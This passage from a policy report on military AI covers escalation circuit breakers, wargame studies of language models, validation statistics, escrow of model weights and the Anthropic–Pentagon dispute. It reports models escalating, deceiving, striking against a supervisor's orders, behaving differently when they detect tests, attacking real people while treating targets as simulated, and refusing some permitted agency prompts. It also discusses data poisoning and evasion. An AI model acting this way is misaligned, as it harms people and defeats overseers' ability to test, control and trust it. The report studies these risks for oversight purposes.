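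Those replies are only partly convincing. A more sensitive index would catch more aggression but also produce more false halts, including ones that an enemy provokes. The exception for defenders requires the software to determine who is defending, which the two sides often dispute. The breaker has no effect if both systems classify their own fire as a proportionate response, and in the example above each system was only responding.

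The last reply depends on what the defender could lose. Losing a border post for an afternoon might be acceptable if it avoids a war. In the article's example of Chinese paratroopers landing in Taiwan, a 15-minute halt could decide whether the attackers hold an airport when their reinforcements arrive. Continued surveillance would reveal those reinforcements but would not stop them. It would also let both sides prepare target lists, so the first minute after the halt could be the most violent of the battle. A treaty could limit these risks by freezing troop movements as well as attacks, but that would extend it far beyond AI.

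A breaker therefore suits accidental escalation better than deliberate attack. In the worked example, both systems only react, so if one stopped completely, the other would have nothing to react to and the exchange would end, even without a treaty. A force could install a breaker on its own systems where accidents are the main worry, such as in a patrolled strait in peacetime, and switch it off when war begins. The Belfer Center mentions a similar measure, automated warning systems that can pause engagements when they detect risk factors. A military might still not accept the disadvantage of stopping first.

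### Experiments on escalation

Researchers have tested language models in simulated crises, but not in the weapons that would take part in a flash war. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), eight copies of one model each led an invented country for 14 simulated days. Every day, each country could choose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to a nuclear strike. The researchers ran ten games for each of five models in each of three scenarios: a calm start, an invasion and a cyberattack.

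The researchers scored each action from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for nuclear attack. All five models escalated at the start, and none de-escalated significantly over a game. GPT-3.5's average score in the calm scenario rose from about 10 to 26. Nuclear attacks made up about 0.2 percent of its actions there, and GPT-4 and Claude 2 never launched one. GPT-4-Base, a version without safety training, chose them about 7 percent of the time. All of these models are long out of date. Scores in some games jumped by more than half in a single turn, with no pattern the researchers could predict. This is the most relevant finding for a breaker, because one that waits for a steady upward trend would miss such a jump.

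A later study by Xu and colleagues (2025) tested 12 models, including o1 and Claude 3.5. According to Fujimoto and Benz's summary in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), models took catastrophic actions and deceived others without being told to, and better reasoning did not reduce the problem. Some launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders. A breaker would therefore have to act through a separate mechanism, such as Oktenli's permission checker.

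*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) had two models play each other in each game as leaders of nuclear powers. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which did not have to match what they had announced. Both sides made nuclear threats in nearly every game. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86 percent of its games, Gemini in 79 percent and GPT-5.2 in 64 percent. Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out nuclear war, and it did so once.

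Twelve of Payne's games had a deadline, and GPT-5.2 escalated much further in those games. Its median peak on an escalation scale that ends at 1,000 was 900, compared with 175 in open-ended games. It crossed the threshold for tactical nuclear use in every game with a deadline and in 17 percent of open-ended games. Two games ended with a decisive nuclear strike on the last turn. This resembles the magnet effect and suggests that a halt announced in advance could provoke a last-minute strike. The comparison is loose, because a deadline in these games meant final defeat for the side that was behind, whereas a halt would not end the contest. Payne also cautions that the deadlines came with different scenarios, so the time limit may not explain the whole change.

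The models also never chose any of the eight concessions on the menu, which ranged from a minor one to surrender, in any game. At most, they reduced the violence. If such models ran the exchange after a pause, the most likely result in the table above is the second row, the same escalation 15 minutes later, unless people used the time to change course.

Payne also added random accidents, which replaced a chosen action with a more extreme one. Only the side that suffered the accident knew about it. Both of GPT-5.2's all-out nuclear wars resulted from these accidents, although the actions it had chosen were already severe. A pause with a working telephone line is meant to clear up this kind of misunderstanding.

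In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) gave eight models many variants of 151 expert-written scenarios, ran each variant five times, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the share of answers that chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8 percent for ERNIE to 23 percent for GLM, both Chinese models. Most of these answers were threats. The rates are much lower than in Payne's games, perhaps because each scenario was a single question with no opponent to respond, although the models and options also differed. The models gave the same answer in all five runs for only 43 percent of the escalation prompts. Someone who set a breaker's threshold from a few test runs could therefore be badly wrong about how the same model would act in the next crisis.

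*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong and colleagues, 2020) describes a wargame by the US research organisation RAND in which the speed of autonomous systems led to escalation that the human players had not intended. Players also changed how much autonomy their systems had in order to signal resolve. A side could similarly switch off its own breaker as a threat. The game was exploratory, so it illustrates how machine speed can cause escalation but can't be used to estimate how often it would.

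None of these studies reports comparing games with an enforced halt to games without one. Brown, Gould and Hamilton want the Pentagon's AI office to run such simulations before anyone negotiates a treaty. Payne's game would be a convenient starting point because its code is public and it already includes accidents and opponents that bluff. Researchers could play each scenario without a halt, with a halt at a known threshold and with a halt at a secret one, and let people revise the models' orders during half of the halts. The results would show whether the prospect of a halt leads models to strike early, and how much of any benefit comes from the pause itself rather than from people revising the orders.

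## Validating a model before it is used

Commanders who set a runtime cap need validation to estimate how often the system makes mistakes. Designers of a permission checker need it to learn where the model is reliable, because the checker won't work well otherwise. Armed forces have long tested weapons before fielding them, but learned models are harder to test because nobody can read their rules in the code and a supplier may replace the model every few months.

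### From operating envelope to approved version

Suppose an army wants a model that recognises howitzers for its loitering munitions. Testers begin by writing down the operating envelope, the conditions for which they will test and approve the system. This might be a mapped farming region in daylight, with at least two kilometres of visibility and at altitudes from 300 to 1,000 metres. Each limit should be something the weapon can measure in flight. A permission checker can compare coordinates and altitude with the envelope, but it cannot easily determine whether a landscape is "similar to farmland".

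The next step is to build tests that resemble real use. The main US rules are in the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which covers operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. Under the manual, developers build the model with training data and tune it with validation data, where "validation" has a narrower meaning than in this section's title. Developers and testers share a set of test data for checking the finished model. Testers also keep an independent test set that developers never see and that shares no items with the other data. This independent set should include conditions absent from training and allow for erroneous inputs.

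Forbidding the training and test sets to share images is a weak safeguard when the images come from video, because two frames taken a second apart are nearly identical. Holding back whole flights or districts for testing would give a more reliable result.

The mix of objects in the test matters as much as their novelty. Suppose the model finds 90 percent of howitzers and mistakes 2 percent of other vehicles for howitzers. In a test with 500 howitzers and 500 other vehicles, it raises 450 correct alarms and 10 false ones, so 98 percent of its alarms are right. In a valley with 10 howitzers and 990 other vehicles, the same model raises 9 correct alarms and about 20 false ones, so only 31 percent are right. An officer who relied on the test figure would trust the model's alarms in the valley far too much.

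Testers then try to defeat the system. The manual requires survivability and lethality tests to include data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the data a model learns from, and evasion, in which the attacker makes an object look like something else. ARI gives the example of tape on a stop sign that made an image-recognition system read it as a speed limit sign. The tests must also cover attempts to query the model or extract information from it, which could help an enemy design a disguise. For the howitzer model, testers might jam satellite navigation in bursts, set out heated dummies and drape nets over real guns.

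After that, real crews test the complete system on the hardware they will use in combat. Engineers often compress a model to fit a drone's small computer, and the manual requires testers to consider the effects because the compressed version may make different mistakes. Testers must also evaluate whether users can predict what the system will do, including outside its envelope, and whether they notice and react when it misbehaves. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) warns that technical measures may not correlate directly with operational performance. For instance, testing only the Patriot system's classifier would not have revealed that the Army had trained crews to trust the system habitually.

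Testers write down the failures they find. A model card, a short document that accompanies the model, lists its capabilities and limitations. The entries need to be specific enough for a commander to act on. If the card records that the model mistakes irrigation pumps for howitzers in low sun, a commander can shorten the runtime cap at dusk. A commander could not make that decision from a note about "reduced accuracy in some conditions".

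An official then approves one version, defined by the exact model weights, software, sensors and settings used in the tests. A hash of the files identifies that version, and a custodian can store a sealed copy. If the supplier changes the weights, the approval should lapse until testers have looked at the new version.

Repeating every test after each update would be slow. The manual lists a faster method, differential testing, which compares the outputs of similar programs. If the old and new howitzer models disagree on 40 of 30,000 images, people can examine those 40 first. The comparison cannot reveal mistakes the two versions share, so the independent test set is still needed. The manual also requires programmes to define what will trigger new tests after fielding, and it requires testers to support ways of returning to an earlier version if a new one performs badly.

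Developers run their own tests earlier, while they can still change the design. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) supports this testing.

The manual, as issued in December 2024, excludes generative AI, which includes language models, and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. The Pentagon planned to add both once test procedures matured. The manual therefore left out the kind of model that helped generate targets in the Iran campaign. It also sets no minimum number of trials or maximum failure rate for the systems it does cover.

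### How many clean trials are enough

Statistics can supply the number of trials once someone has chosen a failure rate. If a system fails with probability *p* in each trial and the trials are independent, the chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5 percent:

*(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n*

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 trials without a failure, testers can rule out a failure rate above about 1 percent, in the sense that a system with a higher rate would pass all 300 less than one time in 20. If any trials fail, testers need more of them to rule out the same rate.

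| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure | Trials needed with two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 | 630 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 | 6,300 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 | 63,000 |

A system whose failure rate is exactly at the bound still has a 5 percent chance of passing. If a developer submits 20 slightly different versions of a model with that failure rate, the chance that at least one passes is about 64 percent. Testers should therefore count every attempt, including the failed ones.

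Targeting models will usually make some errors in testing. If a model makes ten errors in 1,000 trials, its measured error rate is 1 percent, but the 95 percent upper bound is about 1.7 percent. For the system that acts 60 times an hour, with a tolerance of 0.3 expected errors, using the upper bound shortens the runtime cap from 30 minutes to about 18. A cautious force would use the higher rate, especially after a short test.

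### From test hours to cap length

For a system that runs continuously, testers can count hours instead of trials. If it runs for 3,000 hours without a failure, the 95 percent upper bound on its failure rate is 0.001 an hour. The risk of at least one failure during a run is then at most:

*risk in one run = 1 − e^(−failure rate × hours)*

That allows a risk of up to 0.1 percent in a one-hour run and about 2.4 percent in 24 hours. Other amounts of testing give these upper limits:

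| Clean test hours | Bound on failures per hour | 1-hour cap | 8-hour cap | 24-hour cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.01 | 1.0% | 7.7% | 21% |
| 3,000 | 0.001 | 0.1% | 0.8% | 2.4% |
| 30,000 | 0.0001 | 0.01% | 0.08% | 0.24% |

For small risks, the calculation also works in reverse:

*longest cap ≈ tolerated risk × clean test hours ÷ 3*

A force that tolerates a 1 percent risk per run could justify a cap of about 10 hours after 3,000 hours of testing without a failure, but only one hour after 300. This gives developers a reason to test more, since each additional failure-free hour lets them request a longer cap. Even after 3,000 such hours, 24 one-hour runs carry the same 2.4 percent total risk as a single 24-hour run unless somebody reviews the system between runs.

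The formula assumes the failure rate stays the same throughout a run. But some faults build up, such as a navigation error that grows by a few metres an hour or a memory leak that eventually freezes the software. Three thousand one-hour flights would never reveal a fault that appears in the tenth hour. To support a 24-hour cap, testers would need 24-hour runs, and 125 of them would add up to the same 3,000 hours.

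### Outside the tested conditions

The bound applies only to the mix of conditions in the tests. Early models in Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme for analysing surveillance imagery, were trained on data representing US operations in Afghanistan and the Middle East. According to ARI, they were of little use for following refugee movements in Ukraine after Russia invaded, so the programme added satellite images of Ukraine to the training data. Staff noticed that failure, but users may not notice when a model confidently labels the wrong vehicles.

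A small share of untested conditions can account for most of the total risk. Suppose the howitzer model has a failure rate of 0.001 an hour in clear weather, where testers flew all 3,000 hours, and 0.1 an hour in fog, where they flew none. If a tenth of the mission takes place in fog, the average rate is 0.0109 an hour, about 11 times the clear-weather rate. The risk of a failure over 24 hours rises from 2.4 percent to 23 percent, even though the calculation for clear weather was right.

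Testing every combination of conditions soon becomes impractical. Five kinds of terrain, four kinds of weather, three times of day and five levels of jamming make 300 combinations. If 30,000 trials are spread evenly and none fails, each combination gets 100 trials, so testers can bound its failure rate at no lower than 3 percent. They can cover every *pair* of conditions, such as snow with heavy jamming, in as few as 25 well-chosen trials. This is a good way to find faults that two conditions cause together, but 25 trials are too few to estimate how often a fault occurs.

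Trials can also look more independent than they are. Fifty drones that fly over the same valley on the same morning operate in the same light, over the same crops and often the same vehicles. If mist would have made one fail, it would probably have made all 50 fail, so 50 clean flights on a clear morning are closer to one trial than to 50. Simulation has a similar weakness, because 30,000 runs produced overnight bound only the failure rate in the simulator. If the simulator renders smoke unrealistically, all 30,000 runs share that flaw. The Department of Defense requires testers to check how faithfully a simulation represents the system and its surroundings.

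The statistics are even less reliable against an enemy, because the formula assumes that failures occur at random. A paint pattern that fools the model might appear by chance in one image in a million, so 30,000 random trials would probably miss it, but an enemy who discovers the pattern can paint it on every truck. Poisoned training data can have the same effect if it makes the model fail only when a rare marking is present. Random trials without an attacker are therefore weak evidence that the system can withstand deliberate deception. A better measure is how much time and money skilled attackers need to defeat it.

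### Models that recognise a test

A language model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently than it would in use, and testers cannot easily prevent this. Frontier models have become better at recognising tests as their general abilities have grown, according to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). Monitoring a model in use could catch some of what a test misses, but monitoring is also getting harder. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body that tests models before their release, found signs that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026).

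A model that suspects it is being tested may not act differently. Anthropic tried to measure whether suspicion affects behaviour by inspecting models' internal activity during automated audits. cheema reports that in 43 percent of the audit transcripts, Claude Mythos 5.2 seemed to treat the situation as a test and to let this influence a substantive choice. The figures for three other Claude models ranged from 32 to 36 percent. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about whether this made the behaviour better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, an army knows that a test score may be too favourable but cannot correct for it.

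Mistaking a real operation for an exercise may be more dangerous in a targeting cell than the reverse. In July 2026, during a UK AISI cybersecurity test, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack the software supply chain of real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, and its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it acknowledged that an attack would harm real people. Other developers' models gave similar results. A model trained and tested in exercises could likewise treat a list of real buildings as simulated.

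An image classifier that looks for howitzers presumably cannot recognize a test, so this problem mainly concerns decision-support systems built on language models. For those, 30,000 trials without a failure may bound the failure rate only in situations that look like tests. To address this, testers could run the new model alongside the existing process during real operations, without anyone acting on its output, and compare its recommendations with the staff's decisions. They could also give the model pairs of cases that are identical except that one contains signs of an exercise. If its answers differ within pairs, the difference estimates how much testing overstates the model's performance. Matching answers would be reassuring only about the signs that the testers thought to vary.

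### Thirty days from release to use

The Pentagon wants new models much faster than this kind of testing allows. On January 9, 2026, the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Department of Defense, issued an AI strategy based on the premise that "speed wins". *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a summary by the law firm Holland & Knight, describes two provisions that affect validation. The first makes the ability to put a vendor's latest models into service within 30 days of public release a primary criterion for future purchases. The second lets a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly, waive requirements that are not set by statute, and the strategy lists test and evaluation among the possible "blockers".

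Secretary Hegseth's reasoning, given in a speech reported in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, was that barriers in areas such as testing are "now treated as operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences", but untested software is also an operational risk. Manual 5000.101 is a Pentagon rule, not a statute, so the board could presumably waive any part of it that the law does not separately require.

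Kane and Chaudhry write that the strategy requires adoption within 30 days. Holland & Knight describes the requirement more narrowly, as a purchasing criterion. Such a criterion favours fast vendors but does not oblige a commander to use an unvalidated model. Testers face pressure in either case, mainly over decision-support systems, where the Pentagon already uses frontier models.

Thirty days is enough for some tests. A language model can answer 30,000 questions in a few hours, but writing realistic questions and judging the answers takes much longer. If an expert needs five minutes per answer, 30,000 answers take 2,500 hours, or about 16 experts working full-time for a month. Software could grade most of them, but someone would have to validate that software. Exercises with real staff are even harder to shorten, and they are the tests most likely to expose automation bias. A sensible compromise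 would be to let a new model summarise documents after 30 days but keep it away from target lists until the slower tests are complete.

The validation workload also depends on the number of models. Kane and Chaudhry point out that on May 1, the Pentagon raised the number of frontier AI vendors cleared for its most highly classified networks from one to eight, without a matching increase in evaluation staff or infrastructure. If each vendor released a major model every three months, testers would have to start a validation about every 11 days. If each validation took 30 days, two or three would be under way at any time, not counting smaller updates or each model's different uses.

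President Trump's June 5 memorandum, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), tells agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and also to put in place rigorous testing, evaluation, validation and verification. Standard methods for these were due within 120 days, by October 3, for review before any publication. The memorandum also calls for a plan that includes an AI test range, if Congress provides the money.

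The memorandum does not require new models to be in use within a month, although Kane and Chaudhry criticise it for doing so. They are only partly right that it made no office responsible for assurance, because it assigned the test methods to the Director of National Intelligence and to the Secretary of War, acting through the head of the National Security Agency. Their complaint about money is stronger, since test methods would not shorten the queue without testers or a range.

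The memorandum defines reliability as performing without failure "under given conditions", which is what the 3/n rule measures. It defines robustness as maintaining performance in varied circumstances, including outside the intended operating conditions. Trials within the intended conditions cannot establish robustness, however many are completed without failures.

### Certification and Congress

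ARI wants Congress to require certification before the Pentagon awards a contract. A vendor would have to show that its system meets standards for privacy, robustness, oversight, verification and explainability. A compulsory model card would describe the training data and its gaps, the range of conditions in which testers validated the model, the conditions in which its performance is likely to degrade, and its known failures. It would also list uses for which the model is not certified. Manual 5000.101 already requires model cards in test plans, so the main additions are the timing and the list of excluded uses.

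If a model is certified before the contract is awarded, the Pentagon can still decline to buy it. But under the manual, testers use the contract to obtain a developer's weights, training data and technical documents, so early certification would rest largely on tests that the vendor ran or chose to share. A provisional certificate before the award, followed by independent tests of the delivered version, would avoid most of this problem. ARI also proposes no maximum failure rate, so a vendor could disclose a poor result on the card and still argue that it met the standard.

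Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold report that Congress has already required the Pentagon, in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, to develop a standardised framework for assessing the AI models it uses. Because this duty is in a statute, the Barrier Removal Board should not be able to waive it. The department still decides how much weight safety gets within the framework, and Lawfare expects that the result might be less safety-oriented than the act's wording suggests.

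Senator Gillibrand's Senate bill, the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, would classify several uses of AI as high-consequence, including autonomous weapons and software that recommends targets for lethal operations. It would therefore cover the decision-support systems that Directive 3000.09 seems to leave out. Before any such use, an official ranked no lower than under secretary or vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs would have to confirm in writing that the Pentagon had completed realistic testing, documented the known failure modes and prepared fallback procedures. Testing would include adversarial conditions "where feasible".

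The bill is weaker on updates. It would require notice to Congress 15 days before the first deployment of a *category* of high-consequence application, or within 48 hours afterwards in extraordinary circumstances. A new model in an existing category would apparently need no new notice. The bill requires continuous monitoring after deployment but does not state that changing the model's weights ends the approval.

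A later bill from Senators Banks and Gillibrand would cover suppliers with AI contracts worth at least $100 million, according to *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026). These companies would have to disclose their security measures and any incidents in which a model evaded safeguards or acted without prompting, and certify at least every 90 days that this information was still accurate. They would also have to report material vulnerabilities or worrying behaviour within seven days. The disclosures would give testers a better idea of where to look, but a company could certify them without anyone retesting the model.

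The annual defence act is well suited to such proposals because, according to Basumallik and colleagues, it is one of the few bills that Congress considers essential to pass. The Senate committee's draft of the 2027 act would write the directive's human-judgment standard into law, but that standard does not specify a failure rate for testers to test against.

### How safe is safe enough

Khlaaf and Myers West, in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, regard the lack of a numerical risk threshold as the central problem. They trace modern risk thresholds to Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later on civilian nuclear power. Starr recommended an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people, similar to the risks people accept in daily life. He thought engineers should estimate the risk and society should decide how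 much to accept. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies and "AI safety" organisations have taken over that decision and stripped established engineering terms of their meaning.

In traditional engineering, safety means that a system does not harm people or its surroundings, and engineers judge it against a threshold fixed in advance. Khlaaf and Myers West object that AI developers now use terms such as "safety case" and "red-teaming" for exercises that look similar but do not establish that a system is safe in this sense. They call this "safety revisionism". Specialists who spend a week trying to make a model misbehave can find serious faults, but they cannot show that its failure rate is below one in 10,000. A buyer who hears a familiar engineering term may assume that they have.

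The criticism of vague terms is convincing. Manual 5000.101, for example, calls for scientific rigour but sets no pass mark. The charge that AI safety advocates mainly want faster military adoption is less convincing, because ARI's certification scheme would slow purchases and research on whether models can recognise tests has exposed a weakness that counting trials without failures would not reveal.

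Khlaaf and Myers West also reject average human performance as a threshold, because AI fails in different and less predictable ways than people do. That is a good reason not to approve a model merely because its average error rate is lower than a crew's, especially when one fault can affect every copy. But a commander still has to choose between the model and the crew, and will want to know how both perform on the same targets. Starr's figure does not transfer directly to war. The laws of war require weighing expected civilian harm against the military advantage of each attack, so the acceptable risk differs between an isolated radar and a gun beside a clinic.

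Legislators could still set a maximum failure rate for a narrow class of weapon, as the mine protocol does. If the limit were one wrong attack in 10,000 hours of operation, each new version would need about 30,000 hours of testing without one. Fifty drones flying six hours a day would take 100 days to do this, even if every hour counted as an independent test, and by then the supplier might have released another model.

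## Keeping approved models in air-gapped escrow

An official's approval covers one version of a model, so someone has to keep that version and be able to identify it later. Under an escrow agreement, a custodian holds a copy and releases it only under conditions the parties agreed on in advance. An air gap, meaning the custodian's computer is not connected to any outside network, makes the copy much harder to steal or alter remotely.

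### From source code to model weights

Software escrow became common in the 1980s, when companies began to depend on programs that suppliers delivered only as machine code. The suppliers kept the source code, the human-readable form that programmers write and edit, so customers could not repair a program if its supplier went bankrupt. Under an escrow agreement, the supplier deposits the source code with a third party, who releases it to the customer if the supplier fails or stops maintaining the product.

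A deposited AI model is harder to maintain. The customer can use the model with only its weights and the code that runs them, but an engineer cannot read the weights to learn why it mistakes irrigation pumps for howitzers. The customer could train the model further on new examples, but the new version would need its own validation. A deposit therefore helps the customer keep the model running as it was more than it helps them improve it.

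A military might want a model held in escrow so that it can keep operating if the supplier withdraws. It would need a licence as well as a copy, because holding the weights does not give it the right to run them. A military might also want a sealed reference copy so that it can check whether fielded models have changed and go back to the original if they have. For this purpose, users must trust the custodian, which is one reason why deposits between rival states need different arrangements.

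No publicly known military contract or bill requires model weights to be kept in escrow. The closest US rule is the provision in Manual 5000.101 on returning to an earlier version.

### How a deposit would work

Suppose an official has approved version 4 of the howitzer-recognition model. The supplier sends the custodian the weights, the software that runs them, the settings and the test records. The custodian installs everything on a clean computer of the type used in the drone, runs a few thousand test images and compares the results with the records. This test would reveal a missing file before anyone needs the copy in a crisis. Different chips can give slightly different results, so the parties have to agree beforehand how closely the results must match.

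The custodian then computes a hash of each file. SHA-256, a widely used method, produces 256 bits whatever the file's size, and changing a single weight changes about half of them. To alter the model and keep the same hash, an attacker would have to try about 2²⁵⁶ versions, which is far beyond any computer. A computer that hashes one gigabyte a second can process a language model with 70 billion two-byte weights, or 140 gigabytes, in 140 seconds, and a 50-megabyte drone model in a twentieth of a second.

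Next, the custodian encrypts the deposit and stores copies offline in at least two places. To prevent any one person from opening it, the custodian can divide the decryption key among five keyholders so that any three can recover it. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published the method in 1979. In a simple version, the key is the height at which a secret parabola crosses the vertical axis, and each keyholder receives one other point on the curve. It takes three points to determine the parabola, so two corrupt keyholders cannot work out the key. Requiring only three keyholders also allows for absences. If each keyholder independently has a 10 percent chance of being unreachable, at least three of the five are available 99 percent of the time, while all five are available only 59 percent of the time.

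New deposits can enter the vault through a data diode, a cable with a light source at one end and a sensor at the other, so no data can travel back. This prevents theft through the cable, but a malicious file can still come in. To release a model, staff copy it to a new disc and carry it out.

In the field, technicians compare the hash of each munition's files with the approved hash. Checking a sample is a weak defence against selective tampering. If an enemy has altered 5 of 500 munitions and technicians check 50 at random, they have a 41 percent chance of finding at least one. If the enemy has altered 50, the chance is above 99 percent. A better rule is to check every munition each time it starts up. Auditors would also review the log of who opened the vault. They would rerun the stored copy from time to time, because storage media decay and old hardware becomes hard to replace.

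Every step has a precedent outside military AI, but nobody is known to have combined them for a military model.

| Step | Existing practice | Status for military AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Deposit with a custodian | Software contracts | Proposed; under Manual 5000.101, testers can obtain weights by contract |
| Check that the deposit runs | An optional service from escrow companies | Proposed; the Pentagon tests new models but not sealed copies |
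| Hashing | Routine for software downloads | Technically ready; no known rule for fielded weights |
| Offline storage | Backups and cryptographic keys | Proposed for sealed reference copies |
| Release by several keyholders | The internet's root keys | Proposed |
| One-way transfer | Classified networks and nuclear plants | Available, but not as part of an escrow scheme |
| Comparison in the field | Start-up checks in phones and laptops | Proposed |
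| Independent audit | Data centres and escrow companies | Proposed |

### What a matching hash proves

A matching hash proves that a model is unchanged, but it doesn't prove that the model is safe. If someone poisoned the training data before the deposit, the sealed copy and every fielded copy contain the same hidden fault, and all the hashes match. Storage also doesn't make a model easier to predict, so a sealed copy would still fit the descriptions two judges gave at a court hearing on Anthropic's Claude. One said that "the model is still unpredictable" and the other called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

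The hash also has to cover everything that affects the model's behaviour. Suppose the howitzer model reports a target only when its confidence is above 90 percent, and someone lowers that setting to 50 percent. The weights still match the approved version, but the munition now requests attacks on far more objects. A changed instruction or a new database could similarly alter a language model's behaviour. The custodian also needs a separate hash for each compressed version, because compression changes the weights.

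Returning to the sealed copy can also be risky. An enemy that has found a paint pattern that fools version 4 might fake signs of tampering in version 5 so that the force goes back to version 4. The custodian should therefore record which deposits have known weaknesses, and the officer should see that record before ordering a return.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon shows why a military might want an escrow deposit, although neither side is known to have proposed one. Anthropic's terms barred the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare. These limits were purely contractual, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic had no technical means to enforce them and could not directly see how the Pentagon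 used the model.

In autumn 2025, the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept a term allowing "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, arguing in part that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably. On February 24, 2026, Secretary Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, the Pentagon would label it a supply chain risk or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused, and Hegseth formally applied the label on March 3.

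The main technical question was whether Anthropic could interfere with Claude during a war. Under Secretary Emil Michael pointed out that an Anthropic executive had once asked about a contractor's use of Claude in an overseas operation. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Michael saw this as reason to doubt that the company would keep its software running. Anthropic told the court that it had no back door or remote "kill switch".

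The California judge, Rita Lin, found no evidence against that statement. Once Anthropic has supplied a model for the Pentagon's systems, the company cannot access, alter or shut it down. It cannot update the model like ordinary software and has to train a replacement, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before use. The government then changed its argument. In a March 17 declaration, Michael warned that Anthropic might shut off or alter Claude during an operation. A week later, he discussed only the risk from new versions, and government lawyers later argued that Anthropic might supply a "poisoned" one.

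The courts reached opposite results under two different laws. On August 27, Lin set aside one designation and found that the government unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. On September 25, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the other 2–1. The majority answered the kill-switch point by noting that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber".

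Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in November, and the second label remains in force.

### What escrow would have changed

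The main benefit of holding Claude in escrow would have been legal. Contractors and cloud providers already had working copies, but an escrow licence could have stated how long the Pentagon was allowed to keep using them after a break with Anthropic. Escrow would have done little about a remote shutdown, which Anthropic apparently could not carry out anyway.

A clause agreed in 2025 could have given the Pentagon a fixed transition period and spared it and Anthropic an argument over emergency powers. *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that commanders had come to depend on Claude so heavily that the administration would use "government powers" to keep it until a replacement was ready. Anthropic had repeatedly offered to help with an orderly move to another supplier.

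Escrow would not have settled the argument about future versions, because a new model's hash never matches the old one's, whether the supplier has improved the model or poisoned it. Testers would still have to look for hidden faults in the new model, and could return to the sealed version if they found one. The court's remark about amber is a fair objection to relying on the sealed version for long, especially for cyber defence, where attackers keep getting better models. The objection is weaker for a narrow task, because a two-year-old model that recognises howitzers remains useful as long as the guns and their camouflage look much the same.

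An escrow deposit might have weakened the case for applying the label to Anthropic. In its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), the company argued that Hegseth had failed to consider less intrusive measures, including operational controls. It could have proposed a sealed copy with agreed release terms as one such measure. The appeals court might still have rejected it, because the majority accepted Hegseth's preference for "a clean break".

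Anthropic would also have given up bargaining power. It cannot enforce its limits technically, so its strongest sanction is to end the contract. That threat would be much weaker if the Pentagon could then open the escrow deposit. The parties could write the limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons into the escrow licence, but Anthropic would be no better able to detect a breach than before, and the Pentagon would probably not pay for a backup that it could not use for every lawful purpose.

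The hardest clause to draft would be the one defining when the custodian releases the model. Bankruptcy is easy to recognise, but it is much less clear whether a supplier has "withdrawn" if it offers to continue on its existing terms and the government rejects them, as happened here. Each side could claim that the other had ended the relationship, so the agreement would need either a neutral person to decide quickly or a rule that releases the model for a limited period whoever is at fault.

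The appeals ruling may make suppliers more willing to sign such clauses, partly under pressure. The majority read the law to cover a supplier that openly refuses to allow a use, whatever its motive. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from a trade association that backed Anthropic in court, criticises this reading for treating transparent licence terms as a security threat. On the majority's reasoning, the Pentagon might treat a refusal to deposit weights as a supply chain risk.

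A sealed copy also preserves behaviour that the customer may not want. In 2025, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic worked with its partners and the agency to resolve the problem. A military that opened an escrowed copy after a dispute with the developer would have to manage without that help, or retrain the model and validate the result.

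### Isolation and supervision

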